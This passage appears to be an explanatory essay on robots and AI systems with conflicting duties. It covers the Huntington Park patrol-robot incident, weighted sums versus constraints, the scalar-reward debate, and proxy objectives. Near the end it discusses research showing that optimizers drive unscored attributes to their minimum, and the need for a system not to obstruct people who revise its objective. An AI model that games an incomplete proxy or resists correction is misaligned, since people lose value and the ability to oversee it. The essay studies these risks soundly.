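# Conflicting objectives in deployed automated systems, and fixes that create new failures

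## How a machine built for one job acquires others

Automated systems usually enter service with one main purpose. A robot performs a show, a driving program keeps a car in its lane, and a language model answers questions. Owners and users then tend to find more jobs for the system, and these can conflict with the original one. Even if a machine can do each job well separately, two jobs may require opposite actions at the same moment. Adding a part to fix one weakness can also introduce a new failure. Both problems occur in robots, vehicles, aircraft and language models.

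An imaginary theme park buys a walking robot for its main plaza. The maker designed it to entertain visitors by dancing, waving and posing for photographs. In the robot's second season, the park's managers notice that visitors follow it, so they start using it to draw people away from a crowded footbridge. In the third season, after a fight goes unreported for several minutes, they hire a contractor to link the robot's cameras to the security office, so that it sends an alert when its software detects a fight, a fall or a lost child. The robot now has three jobs, and they can conflict. If a fight breaks out during a show, continuing to dance keeps the audience near the fight, which the people who wrote the dance routine had no reason to consider.

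An *objective function* is a rule that scores each possible outcome, and the system tries to maximize that score. The park robot's maker might have written one that adds a point for every visitor who stops to watch and subtracts fifty points for a fall. A *duty* is a job that people expect a deployed system to do, whether or not any objective function represents it. Keeping the footbridge clear became a duty on the day the managers asked for it, but blocking the bridge won't affect the robot's score unless somebody rewrites the maker's rule. Many robots in public places have no objective function for most of what they do, and just follow a route or play a script. A duty may therefore be handled by an objective function, a few lines of ordinary code, or a person at a remote screen, or it may not be handled at all.

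A complaint that "the robot failed" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the robot didn't do what the designer wrote, what the operator wants, or what the public expects. In the park, the designer wrote a rule about audiences, and the managers want a clear bridge and early warning of trouble. A parent looking for a lost child sees that the robot has a camera and a voice and expects it to help, but it keeps dancing. The remedy depends on which of these standards the robot failed to meet. If a rule balances two jobs badly, someone has to change it, but changing the rule won't help if the public expects a service the operator never set up.

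### How the duties pile up

A robot that moves among people often carries cameras and a loudspeaker for its original job, so giving it another job may take little more than new software. In a pilot that ended in April 2026, the Oregon company Daxbot put three robots in a Salem parking garage to deter trespassers. The robots recorded license plates and photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules. According to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, at least nine cities have hired Daxbot to use robots to check whether sidewalks comply with disability-access law. This is more a change of job than an addition, but it shows how little the hardware limits a machine to its first purpose.

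A robot is expensive even when idle, so its owner also has a financial reason to give it several uses. Renting robots out for short jobs has become a business in China. People's Daily Online's *Short-term rental boom puts humanoid robots to work on short gigs* describes a platform run by the robotics firms AgiBot and Flycode that rents out two humanoids and a robotic dog for 2,500 yuan (about $359) a day. In the article, an AgiBot executive presents rental as a way of turning costly fixed assets into on-demand services. The financial motive is harder to prove when a single owner keeps adding jobs, but a high annual bill seems likely to make it hard to justify a machine with few uses.

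A new owner or user can also bring purposes that the maker did not choose. SoftBank, the Japanese technology company behind the humanoid robot Pepper, donated about 30 of them to the Smithsonian Institution, and Smithsonian magazine's *The Smithsonian Is Using a Swahili-Speaking Robot to Break Down Language Barriers* reports that the museums then devised their own uses. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a study of the people who set up, watch over and repair robots, describes a robot that encouraged customers in a Japanese hat store to try on hats. It was first designed to stay inside the shop, but the manager wanted it to invite in passers-by as well, so the team had it move to the entrance whenever the shop was empty. That condition kept the two jobs from overlapping, but the park robot's jobs cannot be separated in this way. A change of owner can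 also redirect a whole product line. After Hyundai bought a controlling stake in Boston Dynamics in 2021, 404 Media notes, the company began pushing toward humanoids for car factories, though its humanoid Atlas also delivered the match ball to a referee at a game in July 2026.

Public expectation can give a machine a new job without anyone deciding that it should have one. People infer what a machine can do from its shape, markings and voice. Ross Knepper, a computer scientist then at Cornell University, told NBC News in *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) that people lack good experience of robots and fall back on films. He said that speech changes their expectations at once, even when the phrases are simple. At the Smithsonian's Hirshhorn Museum in Washington, the hands of the robot Pepper suggested that it could grasp things and respond to touch better than it could. Porfirio and colleagues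 report that visitors handled the hands until they broke.

### Huntington Park, 2019

In June 2019 the police department of Huntington Park, just southeast of downtown Los Angeles, put a patrol robot in Salt Lake Park. The robot, a K5 made by the Silicon Valley company Knightscope, was about five feet tall, weighed almost 400 pounds and had the word POLICE on its egg-shaped body. The city named it HP RoboCop, and in NBC Los Angeles' *HP RoboCop Joins the Force in Huntington Park* the mayor presented it as help for officers on patrol. The department had also praised it when recommending it to the city council. According to city records in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*, the K5 could tell a harmless passer-by from a potential criminal, and its sensors could trigger an alert when a face, license plate or smartphone matched a blacklist.

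Some months into the deployment, a fight broke out in the park's parking lot. Cogo Guebara, there with her children, ran to the robot and pushed its emergency alert button. She told NBC News that it kept ringing and that the robot's voice told her to step out of the way. She kept pushing the button, then crouched in front of the camera, thinking the robot might need to see her face. That did not help either. Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance took away a woman with a bleeding head. The robot continued along its programmed route from the basketball courts to the children's splash zone, humming a spacey tune and pausing occasionally to play a message asking visitors to keep the park clean.

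The way this was described makes it look like a conflict of priorities, in which the robot registered two demands, a patrol and a call for help, and ranked the patrol higher. In one headline, the robot told a woman to go away and then sang a song. In the title of *Incident 77* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI systems, it "ignored" a bystander.

A trade-off computed inside the robot cannot explain why Guebara did not get through to the police. Cosme Lozano, the city's chief of police, told NBC News that the button was not yet connected to his department. Calls went to the robot's supplier, Knightscope, which was also the only party with access to its live video. NBC does not report whether anyone at the company answered Guebara's call. If the programmers had ranked an alert above everything else, so that the robot stopped moving and playing its tune the moment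 she touched the button, her call would still have gone to Knightscope. The same would be true if the robot had no patrol and stood in one place all day. Given the button and the word POLICE, Guebara reasonably expected the robot to summon help, but the city had not yet arranged for the button to bring an officer.

One classification in the incident database lists the nature of the problem as unknown or unclear, and an automated one lists it as a lack of capability or robustness. Neither category covers the missing arrangement between the city and its supplier. The spoken order to step aside may well have come from a routine for clearing obstacles that treated Guebara as one, but no source confirms this.

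Chief Lozano said the department was not advertising the unconnected features, reasonably, because he did not want to promise services that did not exist. But the button itself suggested a working service, and NBC found no sign in the park to correct that impression or explain what the robot did or why it was there. Violeta Alvaraz, a visitor from a neighboring community, asked the reporter whether she should still call 911. She should have, but she had no way to learn that from the robot.

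There was also a commercial reason to leave people unsure what the robot could do. Knepper observed that this uncertainty was central to the robot's value as a security tool, and Stacey Stephens, a Knightscope executive, confirmed it. Stephens said a would-be offender might imagine all sorts of abilities and decide to go somewhere else. That could plausibly prevent crime, at least where the robot is, but bystanders also overestimate the robot and lose time pressing a button that does not reach the police. Orlando Enrique, who worked at the park's snack bar, told NBC that people felt secure enough with the robot around to leave their kids.

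The two interests may conflict less than this suggests. A notice reading "in an emergency, call 911" would have revealed nothing about the cameras to an offender. Knepper thought that the city owed the public an explanation in any case, and that people who understood the robot would change their behavior more predictably, which could help the police reduce crime. Even the robot's maker, Stephens, wanted people to overestimate it less. He disliked the name RoboCop because it suggested that the machine would intervene in crimes.

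Whether the robot deterred anyone is uncertain. In Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) the company published a police analysis that compared June to December 2018, before the robot, with the same months of 2019:

| Salt Lake Park | 2018, no robot | 2019, robot on patrol |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded police activity | 277 | 249 |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 |
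| Citations | 120 | 38 |

Crime reports fell by a large percentage, but the figures cover one park over two half-years, with no comparison site. Part of the park was under construction in 2019, and the number of citations depends on how often officers are there to write them. In NBC Washington's *Security Robots Expand Across US, With Few Tangible Results*, the law professor Ryan Calo expresses a general doubt that any single addition reduces crime. The analysis also describes the robot as operating at full capacity throughout the 2019 period, which contradicts what the chief told NBC News about the button and the video. By February 2020 Knightscope was writing that the button connected people directly to police dispatchers, so the city may have set up that connection by then.

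Huntington Park kept the robot, and Knightscope (2024) announced a renewal for a sixth year, with praise from Lozano. The city is something of an exception. The nonprofit outlet Proof News, in the article co-published with 404 Media, identified at least 21 security-robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 have ended.

In its 2020 account, Knightscope also lists greetings in English and Spanish among the robot's services and calls it an attraction for park visitors. Children followed and high-fived it. HP RoboCop thus combined entertainment with a safety duty, but unlike the imaginary park robot, it started as a patrol machine and became an attraction.

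### Greeters, performers and traffic officers

Robots with several roles are now common, but most, like the Hirshhorn's Pepper, do not mix entertainment with safety. Pepper, which is about four feet tall, answered visitors' questions, posed for pictures, danced and told stories at the Smithsonian (Associated Press, 2018). Porfirio and colleagues describe further uses at the Hirshhorn, where Pepper acted as a live model that imitated artworks on request, showed information about them on its tablet, greeted visitors near the entrance, and served as a teaching tool in a summer program where teenagers learned to program it. Docents also used it to start conversations with visitors.

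Then somebody asked for Pepper to perform comedy at the annual Smithsonian Spelling Bee. Its speech recognition could not handle the spoken prompts, so a staff member triggered each joke by hand. Midway through the event the robot stopped responding, a reset failed, and the staff wheeled it backstage. The result was an awkward silence, which the staff member, who had experience in live comedy, tried to fill. None of these jobs made Pepper responsible for anyone's safety. Instead, museum security staff watched over the robot, and its handlers did not let it move around the galleries.

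According to Robotics & Automation News (2018), one of the Smithsonian's aims for the robot Pepper was to attract people to galleries that few visited, and staff at the National Museum of African American History and Culture found that an introduction from Pepper doubled foot traffic to a second-floor gallery. Pepper could presumably also draw crowds into corridors that should stay clear.

China's rental robots belong in the same category as Pepper. They greet guests one day and perform on stage the next, and AgiBot's executive told People's Daily Online that current rentals center on emotional engagement, live events and bringing in foot traffic. The article mentions no security or crowd-control work. The AgiBot platform opened in December 2025 and soon had more than 160,000 registered users and over 200 orders a day. Usually one engineer accompanies each robot. Entertainment robots still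 have to be safe to stand next to, but that is different from having a duty to keep the public safe. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, reports that a robot on loan from an outside company pulled a student into an unplanned hug during a university performance in Xi'an. She was unhurt, and the company blamed possible radio interference from drones at the venue. The robot had only one job, so its malfunction did not come from conflicting duties.

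The traffic robots of Hangzhou, in eastern China, come closer to the theme-park case. On May 1, 2026, at the start of a holiday weekend, the city's traffic police put 15 of them on duty around the West Lake scenic area and at major intersections. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a robot 1.88 meters tall that moves on four wheels and wears a police cap and reflective vest modeled on the local uniform. It uses a language model to give directions, warns riders who stop over the line or go without a helmet, and makes eight standard traffic-police gestures in time with the signals. If a rider ignores three warnings, it sends a record to a police center. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) explains that a human officer there decides what happens next and that the robot cannot stop or fine anyone.

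The police assigned these duties deliberately. They wanted to free officers from repetitive work, and they gave different sites different tasks. Global Times' *China's first robot traffic police squad begins operations, highlighting tech-driven management* (2026) reports that the robots at West Lake mainly give directions, while those at key urban intersections look for violations. By September, the squad had provided more than 11,000 public services and discouraged more than 230,000 violations, according to police figures in LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). Such numbers warrant some caution, because Reuters said in its report in The Standard, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), that it could not verify the manufacturer's earlier claims. The same report mentions an emergency function that connects users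 with the local police, which Guebara's button did not do, but it gives no instance of anyone using the function.

The robots also work at mass events. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on November 1, 2026, a different model, a humanoid from the Hangzhou company DEEP Robotics, patrolled at the marathon, gave traffic warnings and answered questions. The race had 36,000 runners. A company representative in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots join traffic police at China's Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) called such events a good place for robots to start because the crowds are dense and the tasks repetitive. The robot's job combined public information with crowd and traffic safety, but did not include entertainment.

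Robots deployed to manage traffic can still become entertainment. When the first Hangzhou squad appeared in May, groups of onlookers stopped to photograph and film the robots, according to Euronews' *China* (2026), which does not say that they blocked anyone's way. A photograph in Xinhua's *Intelligent traffic management robots deployed in Hangzhou* (2026) shows one of the robots at an intersection making a heart gesture for pedestrians with the same arms it uses to signal stop. The caption does not mention the state of the traffic lights.

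## When two objectives conflict

The imaginary park robot's jobs do not always interfere with each other. On a quiet morning, it can dance in the plaza while its cameras cover the footbridge. A *conflict of objectives* occurs when no available action is best for every objective, so it depends on the available actions as well as the objectives. If the park stationed a second robot at the footbridge, the first could keep dancing and the conflict would end, even though the objectives would be the same.

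Even when objectives conflict, a designer can rule out some options. Suppose one version of the show scores 3 for entertainment and 3 for crowd safety, and another scores 4 for both. Nobody who cares only about these two things has a reason to pick the version with the 3s. Option A dominates option B if A scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and all such options together form the *Pareto front*. With a finite list of options, a conflict exists exactly when at least two options on the front have different scores. Pareto optimality doesn't help a designer choose among the options on the front, which can differ enormously.

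Two people can also give a robot incompatible orders while sharing the same objective. A manager might tell the park robot to send visitors to the east gate while a guard tells it to send them west, both for safety. The park then needs a rule about whose order counts. Uncertainty about a single objective is another separate problem. If the managers asked for "a safe plaza" and the programmers could not tell whether that meant fewer falls or clearer exits, a phone call would settle it. When objectives conflict, the robot has to give up some of one thing to get more of another, even if everybody agrees and every instruction is clear.

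These problems overlap in practice. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that any decision affecting several stakeholders involves several objectives. The park could score the manager's wishes and the guard's wishes separately and treat their disagreement as a conflict of objectives. Somebody would then have to decide how much each score counts, which is still a question about authority.

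### Three options in a crowded plaza

Suppose a crowd builds up near the footbridge during a show. The park has scored the robot's three options from 0 to 10 for entertainment and for crowd safety. The robot can keep performing, which scores 10 for entertainment and 0 for safety. It can stop the show and guide people away, which scores 0 for entertainment and 10 for safety. It can also slow the show and guide people between dances, which scores 4 for both. All three options are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another improves one score and lowers the other. A manager might well prefer the slow show, which keeps some of the audience happy and removes some of the danger.

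A standard way to combine objectives is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies the score on each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. If entertainment has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, performing scores 10w, stopping to guide scores 10(1 − w), and the slow show scores 4w + 4(1 − w), which is always 4. Performing scores at least 5 when w is one half or more, and stopping to guide scores at least 5 otherwise. One of these two options therefore always beats the slow show, so no choice of weights will make the robot slow down.

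| Option | Entertainment | Crowd safety | Total at w = 0.49 | Total at w = 0.50 | Total at w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Slow the show and guide | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Stop and guide | 0 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the robot from no show to a full show. With equal weights the two extremes tie, so a small mistake in counting the audience would decide between them. A robot that recalculated its scores every second could switch back and forth.

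On a graph with entertainment on one axis and safety on the other, the straight line between the two extremes passes through (5, 5). The slow show lies below that line, in a concave part of the Pareto front. Vamplew and colleagues state that no linear weighting will favor an option in such a position. If the slow show scored 7 for safety, it would lie above the line, and any weight on entertainment between about 0.43 and 0.54 would select it.

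The weighted sum is defensible here if only the average over a season matters. A robot that performed on half of all evenings and guided on the other half would average 5 on each objective, which beats the slow show on both. This defense fails when a good evening cannot make up for a terrible one. That seems to be true of crowd safety, because an empty footbridge on Saturday does not help a visitor who was crushed on Friday.

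### Weights, minimums and strict priorities

A *constraint* is a minimum that an action must meet before any other objective counts. If the park requires a safety score of at least 4, that rules out performing, and the robot picks the slow show, which has the higher entertainment score of the two remaining options. A constraint can therefore select an option that no weighted sum could. But a small change in the minimum can abruptly change what the robot does. A minimum of 4.1 would exclude the slow show too and leave visitors with no entertainment.

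A designer could instead put the objectives in a strict order of priority. The robot would compare its options on safety alone and use entertainment only to break ties. Mathematicians call this order *lexicographic* because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. In the plaza, a robot with this rule would stop and guide.

Each method works badly in some cases. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can outweigh any loss on another. Suppose the park gives safety nine-tenths of the weight. With the scores above, stopping to guide beats performing by 9 to 1. But the maker's original rule adds a point for every visitor who stops to watch, so the entertainment score has no upper limit. When the audience reaches 100, performing scores 10 and beats guiding, which still scores 9. The weights therefore fail when the crowd is large, which is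 also when the footbridge is likely to be most dangerous.

Designers can prevent this by limiting each score. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training AI systems that search for information, adds a bonus for useful searches to a score for the final answer. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But an answer that scores 0.6 can still lose to one that scores 0.5 if the worse answer came from much better searches. To choose the weight, the researchers tested several on 3,840 saved runs and measured how often the bonus reversed a ranking.

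A constraint can lead to bad choices because it ignores how far each option exceeds the minimum. Suppose one show scores 4 for entertainment and 4 for safety, and another scores 3.9 and 9. With a safety minimum of 4, the robot would pick the first show, giving up five points of safety for a tenth of a point of entertainment. It may also happen that no action meets the minimum. If a crowd is so dense that even stopping to guide scores only 3 for safety, the constraint excludes every action, and the software needs a fallback such as "take the safest action available."

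Strict priority can sacrifice a large gain on one objective for a tiny gain on another. On a nearly empty plaza, performing might score 10 for entertainment and 9.9 for safety, while standing guard scores 0 and 10. A robot that puts safety first would stand guard, giving up 10 points of entertainment for 0.1 points of safety. Entertainment would affect its choice only when safety scores tie, which finely measured scores hardly ever do. Rounding safety to whole numbers would produce more ties, but also new thresholds at which the robot's behavior changes suddenly.

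### Robots in hallways

Designers can combine these methods. In *Socially Aware Navigation*, Banisetty, Forer and colleagues (2021) modified a standard route planner so that a robot would keep a polite distance from people. The standard planner adds weighted costs for path length, distance left to the goal, the robot's heading and its closeness to obstacles. This planner treats people and furniture alike, so the robot may pass very close to either.

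The researchers added separate objectives for the robot's distance from each person, from a group, and from a socially suitable spot such as the end of a line. The penalty for coming near a person applies only within 1.5 meters and equals e^(1/d), where d is the distance in meters. It rises from about 2 at 1.5 meters to about 7 at half a meter and 55 at a quarter of a meter.

Every tenth of a second, the planner simulates a range of short movements and discards any that would cause a collision, so avoiding collisions is in effect a constraint. It scores the remaining movements on each objective and finds the Pareto front. A mathematical transformation then removes the dents from the front, so that a simple sum of the transformed scores can select a compromise like the slow show. The standard planner's weighted sum remains one of the objectives, partly because treating its four costs separately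 would have slowed the calculation.

In a simulated hallway, the standard planner took the robot past a standing person without a collision but made no allowance for personal space. The modified planner steered around the person and then returned to a straight path. The team also ran the planner on a real wheeled robot, and tested it in an art gallery scene, with a group of people and in a line. Because the standard planner had no cost for personal space, the hallway comparison shows the benefit of adding a missing objective, but not whether the transformation works better than one more weighted cost would have.

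### Can one number represent several goals?

Researchers disagree about whether a single score can ever be enough. The dispute concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), all at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that maximizing a *scalar* reward, a single number at each step, could account for intelligence and all the abilities that go with it.

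Silver and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance attack against defense and influence against territory without being given a separate objective for any of these. They write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat learning with several objectives as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also cover.

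Vamplew and colleagues reply that lists of rewards are more general than single rewards, because a single reward is just a list with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore also handles single rewards, but the reverse may not be true. They add that a weighted sum cannot reach solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no single reward can represent a strict priority order.

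The point about dents is weaker than it looks, because a single score does not have to be a weighted sum. If the park robot's score were the lower of its two objectives, performing and stopping would each score 0 and the slow show would score 4, so the robot would choose the compromise. The plaza example therefore counts only against fixed weights. This is probably the best reply in defense of Silver and colleagues, who note that a designer can in principle induce any behavior by choosing a suitable reward. Their own hypothesis, which they describe as much stronger, is that intelligent abilities will emerge from the pursuit of many different rewards, including quite simple ones.

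A reward also has to add up over time, which makes choosing a score harder. Suppose the park judges the robot by the lower of its two totals for the whole day. The value of one more dance then depends on how much guiding the robot has already done. A reward based only on the latest moment cannot reflect that dependence unless the robot also observes its running totals.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals such a reward can express. The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, holds that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. They prove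 that a reward based only on the latest observation and action can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- For any two gambles, the preferences either rank one above the other or treat them as equally good (completeness).
- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).
- Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, at the same odds, does not change which of them ranks higher (independence).
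- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Adding the same moment to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that moment (temporal indifference).

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice. They guarantee a score for each complete history, but calculating a reward from that score may require remembering everything that has happened. The temporal indifference condition removes that need.

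A strict priority order breaks the continuity condition. For example, a robot that puts average safety strictly first would rank outcomes with entertainment and safety scores of (10, 5), (0, 5) and (0, 4) in that order, from best to worst. Continuity requires a gamble between (10, 5) and (0, 4) that is exactly as good as (0, 5). Any chance of (0, 4) pulls the average safety score below 5, so the gamble ranks lower than (0, 5). With no such chance, the gamble is just (10, 5) and ranks higher, so no odds produce a tie. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right about strict priorities in general, although a designer with a short list of outcomes that involve no chance could number them in order.

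Completeness may be a more serious obstacle for people who write rewards. The park's managers may have no view on how many spoiled shows would be worth one avoided fall. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode a goal with such incomparable outcomes. If the managers adopt a reward anyway, it will contain an exchange rate between shows and falls that none of them has endorsed. Some tasks also have no suitable reward in certain environments, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves. The paper provides efficient methods for checking whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, constructing it.

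Vamplew and colleagues' strongest argument is practical and holds even if a suitable scalar reward always exists. Somebody still has to write that reward and so fix the balance between objectives in advance. A program that has learned only from the combined reward has no basis for adjusting when priorities change. A program that has learned about each objective separately can switch to a different balance almost at once. Separate scores also let investigators see what trade-off a system made and what it would have done under another.

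Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety, human safety, damage and production as separate objectives might detect that it has never had to make this trade-off between them, and call a person or shut down. They concede that this approach doesn't guarantee control over a system more intelligent than its overseers.

The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues want to explain where abilities come from, and a squirrel or a Go program may well acquire many abilities from one reward. The owner of a deployed machine has the narrower problem that the machine's duties and their relative importance will change. This seems to make the practical case for keeping the scores separate stronger, whether or not a single reward can produce intelligence.

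### What happens to an objective without a score

Both objectives in the plaza had scores, but often only one objective does. The maker's rule, for example, counted the audience but left out the footbridge. Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts, where an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care and courtesy go into it. How burdensome the work is to the contractor depends only on the total effort, not on how it is divided between punctuality and care. The homeowner pays a fixed sum and may add a bonus that rises with measured punctuality. In the model, the job is worthless without any care, and the contractor is willing to do some work even without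 a bonus.

If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, the contractor can earn more without extra effort by moving time from care to punctuality. The contractor therefore spends no time on care, and the job is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would be no better, because the contractor would spend no time on the schedule and do less work overall. With a flat fee, the contractor has no financial reason to favor either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the flat fee is the best contract of this kind, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

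The same reasoning applies to a robot, with time, battery charge and position in place of effort. If a program's score rises with every minute of dancing and does not depend on guiding, the program will maximize its score by dancing for the whole hour, because guiding would take time away from dancing.

This result depends on the tasks competing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider teachers who can earn bonuses for their pupils' test results. If work on basic skills takes time from curiosity and creative thinking, the bonus harms both. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the case for rewarding test results is stronger. Likewise, a dance that drew visitors away from the footbridge would do both of the robot's jobs at once.

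Some pay arrangements fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. They also note that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees running almost identical restaurants kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties. Other explanations are possible, and neither comparison tests the extreme prediction that an unrewarded task gets no effort.

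Employers can split up the tasks, so that one worker does those that are easy to measure and another does the rest. They can also restrict the competing activity, because a rule against it can replace a reward for the neglected task. Similarly, the park could buy a second robot or forbid dancing whenever the footbridge is full. A flat fee is harder to apply to the robot, because a contractor on a flat fee still follows instructions, but a program that learns only from its reward has nothing to learn from if every action earns the same.

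In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the objectives that designers give to AI systems to incomplete contracts, which do not specify the intended behavior in every situation. People manage with incomplete contracts because laws, customs and shared understanding help fill the gaps. The footbridge would be obvious to a human performer for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could draw on this outside structure as people do.

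### When more optimization makes things worse

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they want. A proxy that covers only some of what they want can still be useful, but maximizing it can do harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to determine when it does.

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective based on some but not all of the attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches a maximum or rises without limit. The model includes only one person, with fixed preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell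 leave to future work how to handle uncertain preferences and combine several people's preferences.

The paper illustrates the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more work and money to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values and a floor of zero for each attribute.

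| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so a designer who checked the service partway through would be pleased with it. Later, the true value falls below its starting point while the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same early gains and later losses in their own version, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

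Their first theorem explains the zeros in the last row. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which reaching the floor is a disaster. It applies to any level of true value, however low, if two conditions hold. First, the set of possible states at least that good must be *compact*, which in this model means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, maximizing any incomplete proxy by any optimization method eventually drives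 the true value down to the chosen level or below it, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

Compactness often follows from diminishing returns. As one attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less value, while the losses in other attributes matter more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness is also necessary, because without it they can construct an incomplete proxy that a robot could maximize without lasting harm.

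Several of the theorem's assumptions can fail in real systems. For example, the floor may be too high for a catastrophe. In the table, the true value falls only from 16 to 14.1. If the service had started with a well-being score of 10 and zeros for everything else, the same optimization would have raised the true value from 10 to 14.1. Omitting a duty such as crowd safety is more worrying than omitting the variety of the robot's dances, because crowd safety has a much lower floor.

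Trading one attribute for another may also never lower the true value. Suppose the true value is the sum of two attributes, and the only limit is that this sum cannot exceed 10. A robot at that limit could trade one for the other indefinitely, and the true value would stay at 10. The attributes may also not compete at all, as when cameras can watch the footbridge during a dance.

The theorem also assumes that optimization continues to its limit. Stopping the recommendation service partway would have left its designers with a true value of 20. A machine that follows a fixed route, as the patrol robot in Huntington Park did, does not maximize a proxy, so the theorem does not apply to it.

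Designers could also avoid the harm by having the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so that an increase in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, a person could update the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because in the worst case the robot destroys something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

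The guarantee is much stronger if the robot never wastes resources, so that whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes into the proxy. The person must also choose the proxy attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use, and replace them as the situation changes. Then each period improves the outcome until the most valuable attributes left out of the proxy matter as much as those in it. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable sequence of proxies leads to the best possible state.

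Updating the robot's objective works only if the robot does not interfere with the person's ability to change it and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A dancing robot could draw a crowd onto a footbridge within minutes, so the park could not rely on managers who review the robot's score once a season.

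## When separate functions interfere

Weights, minimums and strict priorities all require one program to compare the available actions. Many deployed systems have no such program and instead consist of separate functions, each with its own trigger and response. The imaginary park robot, for example, could have one function that plays the dance routine at set times, another that walks the robot to the footbridge when a camera counts too many people there, and a third that stops the legs when anything comes within half a meter.

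Such functions conflict only when they need the same part of the machine. The robot can alert the security office by radio while dancing, but it can't dance and walk to the footbridge at the same time, because both need the legs. *Arbitration* is the procedure that determines which function controls a system's behavior at a given moment. It settles the trade-offs that an objective function would otherwise settle, often without anyone having written down what the result should be.

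### Who gets the legs?

Suppose the robot is dancing when the camera counts 51 people on the footbridge, one more than the limit. The guiding function tells the legs to walk to the bridge, while the dance function keeps sending dance steps. If the leg controller follows whichever command arrived last, the robot will alternate between the two and do neither job. Averaging the commands can be worse. If one function steers left around a child and another steers right, the average is straight ahead, toward the child. A car's brake controller can take the stronger of two commands, but then a fault in either function can stop the car in traffic.

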